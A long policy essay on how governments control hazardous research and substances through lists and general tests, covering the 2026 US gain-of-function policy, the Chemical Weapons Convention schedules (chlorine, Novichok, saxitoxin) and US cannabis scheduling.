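The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it produces software for designing new biological agents or uses such software to design one. The exception is work that involves a country, institution or individual of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent based on the computer's results, if that agent would meet either DGOF definition.

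Officials made this choice deliberately, having known about the issue for years. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that NSABB was discussing programs that might work out how to make a pathogen spread faster. In response, the policy has the White House convene a group to monitor biology and AI. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban AI in hazardous biological projects.

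A good argument for this boundary is that a design cannot infect anyone until somebody builds it, and a ban on modelling would probably cover a great deal of vaccine research. But a design is easy to copy, and the person who builds it may have no federal grant. Such a broad exemption is hard to reconcile with the policy's concern about dangerous information.

A separate rule adds a check between designing an organism and making it. According to Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, federally funded researchers must start buying synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy by 13 July 2027.

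### One project under four policies

Suppose a university applies for federal funding to alter a coronavirus found in wild animals. Nobody knows whether the virus can infect people. The researchers don't aim to change its host range, but experts see a small but non-trivial chance that the altered virus could infect a new host.

| Policy | Does the agent qualify? | Does the outcome qualify? | Would the policy have caught it? |
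|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 DURC policy | No, the list has no coronaviruses | Only if the change is reasonably likely | No |
| 2017 P3CO framework | Doubtful, since nobody has shown that the virus threatens people | Only if the agency reasonably anticipates an enhanced pandemic pathogen | Probably not |
| 2024 policy, Category 1 | Only if this virus is on the longer list | Only if the change is reasonably likely | Probably not |
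| 2024 policy, Category 2 | Yes, any pathogen can | Only if reviewers expect an enhancement that could cause a pandemic | Perhaps |
| 2026 policy | Yes, any biological agent can | Yes, a non-trivial chance is enough | Yes, for independent review, if the consequences could be significant |

If the researchers did aim to change the host range and the consequences could be significant, the 2026 policy would prohibit federal funding. Under the 2024 policy, the project could have gone ahead after review.

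The general test works better here because it can cover a virus that nobody has studied, and a lack of evidence about the virus doesn't count as evidence that it is safe. The test could still fail if the researcher decides that the consequences would be minor and the agency agrees. NIH made a similar judgement about the bat viruses in the EcoHealth grant. The word "could" in the test makes that judgement harder to defend than it was under P3CO, and an audit might catch the mistake.

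### Too permissive or too restrictive?

The government's main argument for the general test is that it is simpler. Its summary of the policy describes a single, clear standard in place of several complex and subjective ones. Researchers now have one policy to read, and none of them can avoid review by choosing an unlisted agent. The lawyer Baer (2026), in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, also reads the policy as covering any biological agent rather than specified pathogens. But the new standard is no less subjective, because it depends heavily on an estimate of what might happen to society.

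The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has pressed for tighter rules since the bird flu papers, so he has little reason to exaggerate how vague the 2026 rules are. He gave the 2024 policy an A minus and praised it as clearer and more specific than its predecessors (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. But by July 2026 he thought the results could range from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

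Others expect the policy to do more harm than good. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon she thought it was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) supports strong oversight but warns that shutting down such broad categories of research would hamper outbreak response. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). ASM's members are not neutral, since they do this research and would lose funding, but they also know best what it contributes.

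There is already some evidence of over-classification. Two days after the 2025 order, NIH announced that it would refuse new applications for DGOF research and suspend existing work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. It then went through its grants and suspended more than 40. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. In seven and a half years under P3CO, NIH had referred only four projects for review.

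A likely explanation is that tuberculosis researchers routinely study drug resistance, and resistance to treatment is one of the seven outcomes. Staff with an urgent order and a broad definition probably flagged whatever seemed to fit. Some of the suspended projects may have been dangerous, but it seems unlikely that about half of the country's most worrying experiments involved a disease that drugs can usually cure. NIH was also applying the order's wording, which differs slightly from the 2026 policy's.

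The more burdensome a control is, the stronger the case for a narrow trigger, and a ban is more burdensome than any review. The 2026 policy sensibly starts with a brief check of every proposal, but its ban depends on the same loose test of consequences as its review. A ban limited to experiments that could start a pandemic or cause comparable harm would have been easier to justify.

Clear guidance could fix part of this without a new policy. Agencies could publish worked examples and name organisms that seldom need review, much as NIH once exempted particular laboratory strains. This would give researchers some of the predictability of a list, and the general test would still apply to unlisted agents.

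### What exists in December 2026

The agencies have apparently not published that guidance, and there has been no known announcement of the review body.

| Requirement | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies establish the review body | 18 October 2026 | No known announcement |
| Agencies issue guidance to institutions | 17 November 2026 | NIH's was still awaited in late November |
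| Institutions set up review entities, training and procedures | 16 January 2027 | Not yet due |

In late November, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy as a future change and advised researchers to keep watching for agency guidance. NIH had published its instructions on buying synthetic DNA on 13 November, so work on related rules was continuing. Agencies also have some room to argue about whether their guidance is late, because one passage of the policy allows 120 days for guidance to institutions and another allows 180 days for each agency's implementation guidance.

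The delay matters because the 2025 suspension stays in force until both the guidance and the review body exist. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed that projects the agency had flagged as potential DGOF research would remain paused until then. These projects can receive funding if reviewers conclude that they are not DGOF research, but there seems to be nobody to review them, so the government is in practice treating potential DGOF research much like the prohibited kind. Some of this work may have been on hold for well over a year.

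Universities must have their review entities and training in place by 16 January, and each week without guidance leaves them less time to find out what the agencies expect.

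## How do the chemical weapons schedules work, and what did they miss?

American dual-use policy took 14 years to move from a list of agents to a general test. The Chemical Weapons Convention has used both since it came into force in 1997. Its general test, the general purpose criterion, defines what counts as a chemical weapon, and its three schedules list the chemicals that governments must report and open to inspection. A toxic chemical missing from the schedules is still illegal as a weapon, but inspectors are much less likely to find out who is making it.

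The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, runs the treaty. Its 193 member states meet once a year as a Conference, and 41 of them sit on an Executive Council that meets more often. A Technical Secretariat under a Director-General employs the inspectors.

### What puts a chemical in each schedule

OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sets out the guidelines. They cover toxic chemicals and also precursors, the ingredients that go into making them.

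| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Someone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a chemical weapon | No such criterion | Someone has produced, stockpiled or used it as a chemical weapon |
| Danger | High risk: its toxicity and other properties "would" enable its use as a weapon, or it closely resembles a Schedule 1 chemical | Significant risk: its properties "could" enable such use | Risk: its properties "might" enable such use |
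| Role as a precursor | Final step in making a Schedule 1 chemical | Final stage of making, or otherwise important to making, a Schedule 1 chemical or a toxic Schedule 2 chemical | Important to making a Schedule 1 chemical or a Schedule 2 precursor |
| Legitimate use | Little or none | Not produced in large commercial quantities | May be produced in large commercial quantities |

Member states must take these criteria into account, but the annex gives no formula for combining them and no numerical threshold for toxicity. The difference between "would", "could" and "might" is too fine to sort many chemicals by itself. The row on legitimate use is easier to apply because anyone can look up a chemical's industrial production volume. UK government guidance (2016) for companies expecting an inspection describes the schedules as roughly based on commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare.

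Phosgene shows how much commercial use affects which schedule a chemical is in. It is usually blamed for most of the gas deaths of the First World War, yet the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site lists it in Schedule 3, along with hydrogen cyanide. Manufacturers use both in large amounts, phosgene mainly for plastics. If phosgene were in Schedule 1, no country could hold more than a tonne of it, and much of the plastics industry would have to close.

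The treaty's negotiators considered the cost of safeguards (C in the threshold rule) when they assigned chemicals to schedules, whereas biosafety committees rank a pathogen by its danger and consider that cost later, if at all. Including the cost is sensible for deciding how strictly to control something, but it makes a schedule number a poor guide to how deadly a chemical is.

### What governments must declare, and what inspectors visit

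Governments collect figures from companies and laboratories and declare them to the OPCW every year. Inspectors can then make routine visits to sites above a second, often higher threshold.

| Chemical | A site declares above | Routine inspections apply above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, at a country's main facility or its facility for protective work | Any amount | Any amount |
| Schedule 1, at other research, medical or pharmaceutical facilities | 100 g a year | 100 g a year |
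| Schedule 2, the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| An unscheduled organic chemical that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| All unscheduled organic chemicals together | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to sites that produce, process or consume a chemical, while those for Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals apply only to sites that produce one. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt from the thresholds in the last two rows.

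The schedules also carry different kinds of safeguards. A country may use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. It can hold at most one tonne of them in total and acquire at most one tonne in a year, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*. It can send them only to another member state, which must not pass them on, and both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the transfer.

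For less tightly controlled chemicals, the safeguards are mostly paperwork and occasional inspections. An inspection of a Schedule 2 site can last up to 96 hours, with at least 48 hours' notice, according to *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* on the same website. At a site that makes only unscheduled chemicals, inspectors normally have 24 hours and must give 120 hours' notice.

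The OPCW inspects those unscheduled sites because a plant that makes one organic chemical can often switch to another. The inspectors mainly check that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there, and they choose sites partly at random. *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* limits each country's annual inspections of Schedule 3 and unscheduled sites combined to three plus 5% of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites can receive up to eight inspections a year. One with 1,000 can receive only 20, so each site would be inspected on average once every 50 years.

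### The general purpose criterion

The thresholds have no bearing on what counts as a weapon. In Article II of the treaty, which OPCW publishes online, a toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Such a chemical, or a precursor of one, is a chemical weapon unless it meets two conditions:

- **Purpose.** Its owner intends it for something the treaty permits. That means peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, or law enforcement, including riot control.
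- **Type and quantity.** The kind of chemical and the amount are consistent with that purpose.

This is the general purpose criterion. Chlorine meets both conditions in a waterworks but neither in a bomb. The annex states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* adds that poison inside a bomb or shell, the usual picture of a chemical weapon, is only a small part of what the treaty bans.

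The condition on quantity is useful because intentions are hard to prove. Suppose a company holds 20 tonnes of a highly toxic chemical and claims to need it for laboratory research. No laboratory needs that much, so nobody has to prove what the company's directors were planning.

Unlike an unlisted pathogen under the 2012 DURC policy, an unlisted chemical escapes only the routine checks. The general purpose criterion still applies to it, banning any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon. The criterion can't replace the checks, because a customs officer can look up a chemical's name but not its buyer's intentions.

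### Chlorine in Syria

Chlorine is not in any of the schedules. The German army used it as a weapon at Ypres in 1915, and industry now makes tens of millions of tonnes a year, so it seems to fit the guidelines for Schedule 3. The rules for unscheduled chemicals don't cover it either, because they apply only to organic compounds and chlorine is an element. A factory can therefore make any amount of chlorine without declaring it to the OPCW.

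Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over the stockpile it declared. In 2014, an OPCW fact-finding mission concluded that someone had used chlorine as a weapon, systematically and repeatedly, in villages in northern Syria. A joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations later blamed government forces for several chlorine attacks. In 2023, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. Bashar al-Assad's government denied using chemical weapons.

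The general purpose criterion allowed the investigators to call these chemical attacks even though chlorine is not on a schedule. Listing it probably would not have prevented them. Schedule 3 declarations cover only producers and begin at 30 tonnes, whereas the attackers used chlorine by the cylinder, so a government could still have taken cylinders from a water treatment works unnoticed. In the threshold rule, e would have been close to zero, while C would have included declarations from chlorine plants worldwide. The negotiators were probably right to leave chlorine out, even though criminals and armies can obtain it more easily than almost any other chemical weapon.

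### Why nobody had listed the Novichok agents

The schedules also left out Novichok agents, a different kind of omission because these chemicals have almost no peaceful use. They are nerve agents, which stop the body from controlling its muscles, and Soviet scientists reportedly developed them late in the Cold War. On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia with one in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but the same chemical killed a woman after a second incident in nearby Amesbury that June. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

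The agents had been an open secret for years, and Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme, described them in a 2008 memoir. Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, gives the best account of why they remained unlisted. Kelle was a policy officer at OPCW from 2013 to 2019, so he saw most of these events from inside the organisation.

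Part of the problem was a lack of evidence. In 2011, OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, reviewed the published claims about these agents and found nothing that could verify them. Authors disagreed about what the agents were, and many of the chemicals they described had no experimental data behind them. The board had little more evidence when the Director-General asked for its advice in May 2018.

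Procedure was another obstacle, because only a member state can propose a change to the schedules and none had done so. Some states had reasons to keep quiet, since listing a chemical reveals to everyone, including would-be poisoners, that governments believe it works as a weapon. In a leaked 2009 cable, the United States told its diplomats not to start conversations about Mirzayanov's book. Even today, neither the annex nor the OPCW's handbook of chemicals uses the word "Novichok".

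The argument for secrecy was weaker by 2009 because Mirzayanov's descriptions were already on sale, but official confirmation would still have shown readers which of several conflicting accounts to believe. The states that stayed silent accepted a definite lack of routine checks on some of the most toxic chemicals ever made in order to avoid a risk that nobody could measure.

### What being unlisted cost

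Sanders-Zakre (2019), in *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List*, makes clear that the treaty already prohibited the use of Novichok agents as weapons. Canada's ambassador, Sabine Nolke, argued for listing them because it would subject them to declaration and verification. The practical differences are:

| | Unlisted nerve agent | Schedule 1 nerve agent |
|---|---|---|
| Use as a weapon | Banned | Banned |
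| A stockpile of weapons | The country must declare and destroy it | The country must declare and destroy it |
| A laboratory that makes 1 kg a year for medical research | No routine declaration or inspection | Government approval, annual declarations and inspections |
| A shipment to another country | No notice to OPCW | Only to a member state, with 30 days' notice |
| National limit | Whatever suits a permitted purpose | One tonne for all Schedule 1 chemicals together |

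Nerve agents usually contain phosphorus, so an unlisted one would come under the rules for unscheduled organic chemicals, but only above 30 tonnes a year, which is far more than a laboratory or an assassin would need.

Listing the agent earlier would probably not have prevented the Salisbury attack, if Britain was right that Russia was responsible. Britain told the Executive Council that Russia had for many years failed to declare weapons programmes dating from the 1970s. The duty to declare weapons programmes covers unlisted agents too, and a government that ignores it would be unlikely to make the declarations required for Schedule 1.

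Listing a chemical controls it better when the people who hold it follow the rules. Listing obliges governments to find out which of their laboratories work with an agent, and makes it harder for someone to divert a small amount unnoticed. It also led the OPCW to add data on the new agents to the database its laboratories use to identify samples. The advisory board had asked for such data in July 2018 because laboratories can struggle to identify a poison they have no record of.

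### How Article XV changes a schedule

Most treaties are hard to amend, and the main text of this one is no exception. A special conference has to approve an amendment by a majority of all member states, with none voting against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify it. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XV Amendments* also sets out a simplified procedure for technical and administrative changes to the annexes, which covers every change to the schedules:

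1. A member state sends a proposal to the Director-General, who circulates it.
2. The Director-General evaluates its consequences within 60 days.
3. The Executive Council recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
4. Member states have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation stands.
5. If any state objects, the Conference decides at its next session. It tries to reach consensus but can fall back on a two-thirds vote.
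6. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies members.

A single government can therefore delay a change to the schedules but can't veto it. If nobody objects and the Council uses all the time it is allowed, the procedure takes about a year.

OPCW had used the simplified procedure before. The front matter of OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* records changes to other annex provisions that took effect in 1999 and 2005. Nobody had used it to change the schedules themselves until the Salisbury attack:

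| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attack in Salisbury |
| 4 April 2018 | Guatemala raises the possibility of using Article XV |
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1 |
| 30 November 2018 | Russia makes a counter-proposal |
| 14 December 2018 | The Director-General evaluates the joint proposal |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the joint proposal |
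| 25 February 2019 | The Executive Council rejects Russia's proposal |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the first recommendation, and Burundi to the second |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts the joint proposal and most of Russia's |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect |

The law changed 27 months after the attack. More than seven of those months passed before anyone made a formal proposal. In April 2018 several delegations, including Russia's, had asked the OPCW's staff to start work on an amendment, and Kelle thinks the delegations did not fully realize that a member state had to request one. Once there was a proposal, the Director-General and the Council used nearly all the time available to them. The Director-General's evaluation came 59 days after the proposal, according to the dates in the Government of Canada's copy of the decision, and the Council's recommendation came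 on day 90.

### Russia's objection and counter-proposal

Russia called the joint proposal politically motivated. It dissociated itself from the Council's decision in January 2019 without blocking it, then formally objected a few days before the 90-day period ended. Without that objection, the change could have taken effect in about October 2019, so the delay was roughly eight months.

The counter-proposal had five parts, and Russia insisted that the Council accept or reject them together. The Technical Secretariat judged that only four met the guidelines for Schedule 1. The Council rejected the package, which Russia blamed on "politicized causes". Nolke said Russia was trying to distract attention from the use of Novichok.

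She may have been right about the motive, but four of the five parts of Russia's proposal had merit. Two overlapped with the joint proposal, one added another nerve agent, and one covered two groups of chemicals, unrelated to Novichok, that appear in patents issued to the US Army in the 1980s. Listing those two groups embarrassed the US a little and closed a gap in the schedules. Russia eventually dropped the fifth part, and the Conference adopted everything else by consensus, in two decisions taken together.

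This was a good outcome for an organisation whose members were accusing one another of using chemical weapons. The published guidelines helped by giving the Secretariat a basis for rejecting one part of Russia's package without dismissing the rest.

OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) told governments to notify transfers of the new chemicals from the day the new entries took effect. A government with an undeclared laboratory already working on these chemicals had until 2 October 2020 to declare it if the work was to continue in 2021. OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024) covers the 2,236 scheduled chemicals that members had declared by the end of 2023, and 84 of them are from the new entries.

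### The next unlisted agent

In August 2020, about ten weeks after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Germany, where doctors were treating him, asked the OPCW to analyse samples. The poison was another Novichok nerve agent, and it was not in any schedule, although it combined features of several chemicals that members had just added to the schedules.

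The joint proposal defined whole families of chemicals, rather than naming them one at a time, to avoid leaving gaps. Kelle calculates that a definition of this kind can cover about 300 billion possible chemicals, most of which have never been made. But the poison used on Navalny fell just outside the defined families. Kelle concludes that no list, however long and sophisticated, will ever be complete.

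Broad families also make the schedules harder to use. A chemist can work out whether a chemical belongs to a family, but a customs officer can't do so from an alphabetical list. Researchers have described software that could do this check, but it needs more development before non-chemists can use it routinely, and member states would have to agree on how to test it.

The poison used on Navalny was not on the schedules, but that was not what protected whoever used it. Russia at first suggested that the OPCW send a team, but the visit never took place. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other states used a formal treaty procedure to put four questions to Russia, which replied with a long set of documents that did not address them. The treaty's strongest tool is a challenge inspection, in which one member demands that inspectors visit another at short notice. No member asked for one in the treaty's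 first 25 years. Kelle doubts that one would have proved who poisoned Navalny, and expects it would have divided the members further.

### When the controls were too strict

Saxitoxin is an example of the opposite error. It is a natural poison that builds up in shellfish during some algal blooms and can kill people who eat the shellfish. The United States had developed it as a weapon, and the treaty's negotiators put it in Schedule 1. But more than 30 countries also needed small quantities to calibrate their shellfish safety tests.

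Before the Chemical Weapons Convention, a laboratory could get a new supply of saxitoxin within days. Once governments had to give 30 days' notice of every transfer, delivery could take six or eight weeks, according to OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998). Red tides are unpredictable, so laboratories could not reliably order in advance. Countries that could not purify their own supply of a radioactive form used in research could no longer get it, and some work on antidotes stopped. Thirteen scientists at the seminar signed a statement saying that the notice period put lives at risk.

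Their case was very strong, although they stood to benefit from easier supply and the seminar's report does not identify anyone who died because of a delay. One supplier shipped the toxin in units of 360 micrograms, and the amounts needed for testing were far below what would kill one person. For such a shipment, L is close to zero, so almost any burden makes the stricter safeguard a mistake.

The fault was that the rule on transfers ignored quantity. A research laboratory could make just under 100 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical each year without declaring anything to the OPCW, but it had to give a month's notice before sending even a fraction of a milligram abroad.

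Members corrected this through Article XV. From 31 October 1999, they could give notice of a medical or diagnostic transfer as late as the time of the transfer if it was 5 milligrams or less, enough for about 13 of the supplier's units. Saxitoxin stayed in Schedule 1. The members relaxed only the safeguard that was doing harm, which must have been easier to agree on than moving a known weapon to a lower schedule.

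The scientists had asked for the exception to cover urgent research as well as health needs, but research shipments still require 30 days' notice unless they count as medical or diagnostic. National rules can also add time. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires three days' notice of an import that qualifies for the exception, and 45 days for any other Schedule 1 chemical.

### Sedatives in the air

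The general purpose criterion also has a gap, because it permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control". Tear gas clearly qualifies, since the treaty defines riot control agents as unscheduled chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends. But the word "including" suggests that law enforcement covers more than riot control, and governments disagreed about how much more.

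In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an aerosol of powerful opioids into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding more than 800 hostages. The drugs ended the siege but killed more than 100 hostages. Opioids and similar drugs act on the central nervous system. A dose that sedates one person can stop another from breathing, and nobody can control how much each person in a crowded room inhales.

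In December 2021, the OPCW's Conference decided that using such chemicals as aerosols is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, and Russia voted against. The Conference did not add the chemicals to the schedules. Many are ordinary anaesthetics and painkillers that hospitals need and national drug schedules already control, and chemists can readily produce new variants. Because the decision restricts a purpose rather than listing specific chemicals, it covers new variants without restricting hospital use.

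The decision also has less force than a schedule entry. It doesn't require anyone to declare stocks of these drugs or admit inspectors, and it doesn't cover delivery by other means, such as a dart. A government that voted against it may still read the treaty differently.

The OPCW has been looking for ways to detect unlisted chemicals. In 2020 its Scientific Advisory Board invited outside scientists to suggest how plants might provide evidence of a chemical release, which could help investigators who don't know which poison to look for. Kelle recommended that members reaffirm the general purpose criterion at their 2023 review conference and make clear that it applies to assassinations as well as war. The conference ended without an agreed final document.

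## What does drug scheduling show about correcting a wrong tier?

National drug laws also use schedules, and the American ones date from the Controlled Substances Act of 1970. Unlike chemical weapons or escaped viruses, drugs mostly harm people one user at a time, through dependence, overdose and related crime, and a single drug in the wrong schedule is unlikely to cause thousands of deaths in a day. The schedules are still useful for studying mistakes, because people have been trying to move cannabis to a different one since 1972.

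### Five schedules and three triggers

The Drug Enforcement Administration's *Controlled Substance Schedules* classifies drugs by whether they have a currently accepted medical use in the United States, their relative potential for abuse, and how likely they are to cause dependence.

| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use? | Dependence | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | No, and no accepted safety under medical supervision | No criterion | Heroin, LSD |
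| II | High | Yes | Severe | Fentanyl, cocaine |
| III | Less than I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical, or high psychological | Ketamine, anabolic steroids |
| IV | Low compared with III | Yes | Limited compared with III | Diazepam (Valium) |
| V | Low compared with IV | Yes | Limited compared with IV | Some codeine cough syrups |

Medical use, rather than danger, separates Schedule I from Schedule II. Fentanyl has killed far more people than LSD, but it is in the less restrictive schedule because doctors use it for pain. A drug with little potential for abuse and no accepted medical use also has no obvious place in the schedules.

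*How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act* (Kreit, 2026) says that the act doesn't define the criteria for Schedule I and that DEA has long read them strictly. In September 2026 GAO reported on how agencies apply the criteria. According to a blog's account of that report, *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which evaluates drugs for HHS, has never written down what "potential for abuse" means. FDA staff rely on professional judgement and learn the method from colleagues.

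GAO also found that DEA had followed HHS's recommendation in all 84 cases with a final decision. DEA has to give HHS's scientific findings great weight, so its agreement is a reassuring sign of co-operation but not an independent check on the recommendations.

### Four ways to change a schedule

| Route | What it requires | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rulemaking | An HHS evaluation, eight statutory factors, a public proposal and a hearing if someone is entitled to one and asks | All cannabis, proposed in 2024 and unfinished |
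| Temporary order | An "imminent hazard to the public safety" | 7-OH, a chemical found in the kratom plant, planned in July 2026 |
| Treaty order | A drug treaty that requires control of the substance | Medical cannabis, April 2026 |
| Act of Congress | A vote, with no scientific findings | Fentanyl-related substances, 2025 |

Temporary scheduling can only put a drug into Schedule I, so the law has an emergency procedure for tightening controls but none designed for loosening them. Ordinary rulemaking is slow whether it tightens or loosens controls. FDA took three years to return a recommendation on xylazine, a veterinary sedative that dealers mix into street drugs, and DEA had not finished its review by spring 2026.

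### Cannabis from 1970 to 2023

Congress put cannabis in Schedule I when it passed the act. The health department had recommended this in 1970 because so little was known about the drug, but only temporarily, until studies already under way were complete. In 1972 a national commission recommended ending criminal penalties for possessing small amounts for personal use, but cannabis stayed in Schedule I.

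That year the National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML) petitioned to move it. In 1988 DEA's own administrative law judge recommended Schedule II, and the agency's head refused. A federal appeals court sent the refusal back in 1991, because parts of DEA's test for accepted medical use, such as the drug's general availability, seemed impossible for an illegal drug to meet. DEA replaced the test in 1992, refused again, and won in court in 1994, 22 years after the petition. Later petitions failed too:

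| Filed | Refused | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2001 | 6 years |
| 2002 | 2011 | 9 years |
| 2009 and 2011 | 2016 | 7 and 5 years |

The five-part 1992 test required a drug to have known and reproducible chemistry, adequate safety studies, well-controlled trials showing that it worked, acceptance by qualified experts, and widely available scientific evidence. In practice, the test came close to requiring FDA approval.

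In October 2022 President Biden asked for a review of how cannabis was scheduled. HHS wrote a new two-part test, as Bureaucracy Times' *A Public Hearing Got Stayed for a Year While Nobody Could Agree* (2026) explains. Licensed practitioners in state programmes had to be using the drug widely as medicine, and credible science had to support at least one of those uses. HHS concluded that cannabis passed and recommended Schedule III in August 2023. In April 2024 the Justice Department's lawyers decided that DEA's older test was too narrow and that passing the new one was enough.

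HHS's test relies partly on widespread use, which is poor evidence that a medicine works, since doctors have often prescribed useless ones. The test also requires scientific support, which reduces that problem, though the standard is lower than for FDA approval. But the old test was too strict as a definition of medical use, because a drug can have a real medical use before any company has paid for the trials needed to sell it.

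### The legal position in December 2026

DEA proposed moving all cannabis to Schedule III in May 2024, but the hearing stalled in January 2025 over a procedural appeal. After an executive order from President Trump that December, the Acting Attorney General moved only some of it, using the treaty route. The order took effect on 28 April 2026. Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) sets out what it covers:

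| Product | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cannabis covered by a state medical licence | Schedule III |
| Any FDA-approved product containing THC from the cannabis plant, unless already rescheduled | Schedule III |
| Other cannabis, including recreational cannabis that is legal under state law | Schedule I |
| Hemp | Not a controlled substance |

THC is the main intoxicating chemical in cannabis. Hemp can legally contain up to 0.3% THC. Congress changed the measure for this limit from one form of THC to total THC, effective 12 November 2026. From that date, the cannabis rules cover some products that used to count as hemp.

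Moving medical cannabis to Schedule III did not make every medical seller legal. Businesses must register with the DEA, and cannabis itself still lacks FDA approval. In *DEA's Medical Cannabis Rules Are Working As Intended*, Jackson (2026) argues that the new rules make sense for a pharmaceutical drug but not for cannabis.

The wider proposal is still undecided. A new hearing began on 29 June, and in August the government asked the judge to recommend Schedule III for all cannabis. *Marijuana Rescheduling* (Hasse, 2026) reports that the opponents' brief cited DEA's own pharmacologist 25 times, while the government's brief mentioned her once. The judge paused the case on 29 September to consider GAO's report, then refused to reopen the hearing but allowed more briefs. *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026) reported on 6 November that the parties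 had filed them. No ruling is known since then, and any ruling would only be a recommendation.

In May, two groups, one of them a drug-screening association, asked a federal appeals court to set aside the April order (Smart Approaches to Marijuana's *Petition for Review* (2026)). The treaty route lets the government skip the usual findings, but in 1977 the same court held that DEA must still consult the health department (HHS) in some cases. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) states that HHS's 2023 evaluation satisfies any such duty.

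People fight so hard over cannabis's schedule partly because it affects the industry's taxes, which have nothing to do with how dangerous the drug is. Businesses that illegally sell Schedule I or II drugs cannot deduct ordinary expenses from their federal taxable income. Suppose a dispensary has $1 million left after paying for its stock and spends $800,000 on wages and rent. At the 21% corporate rate, it owes $210,000 under Schedule I, which is more than its $200,000 profit. Under Schedule III, it owes $42,000.

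### Scoring drugs by harm

For *Drug harms in the UK* (2010), the psychiatrist David Nutt and his colleagues King and Phillips tried to measure harm separately from the drugs' legal status by having a group of experts score 20 drugs at a one-day workshop. The British government had dismissed Nutt as its chief drugs adviser in 2009 after he criticised its cannabis policy.

They used 16 criteria. Nine covered harm to users, such as death, dependence and lost relationships, and seven covered harm to others, such as injury, crime and economic cost. On each criterion the most harmful drug scored 100, and the experts scored the others against it. They then weighted the criteria and added up the results:

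| Drug | Harm score | British class in 2010 | US schedule in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 72 | None | None |
| Heroin | 55 | A (strictest) | I |
| Crack cocaine | 54 | A | II |
| Methamphetamine | 33 | A | II |
| Tobacco | 26 | None | None |
| Cannabis | 20 | B | I |
| Ecstasy | 9 | A | I |
| LSD | 7 | A | I |
| Magic mushrooms | 6 | A | I |

The scores had almost no correlation (0.04) with British legal class. The mismatch remains even without alcohol and tobacco, because Class A includes both heroin and magic mushrooms.

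The ranking doesn't depend much on the weights. Harm to users made up 46% of the total weight, and that share would have to rise to nearly 70% before crack overtook alcohol. In 2015 a panel of 40 experts from across the European Union produced a similar ranking, though it used the same criteria and Nutt was again a co-author.

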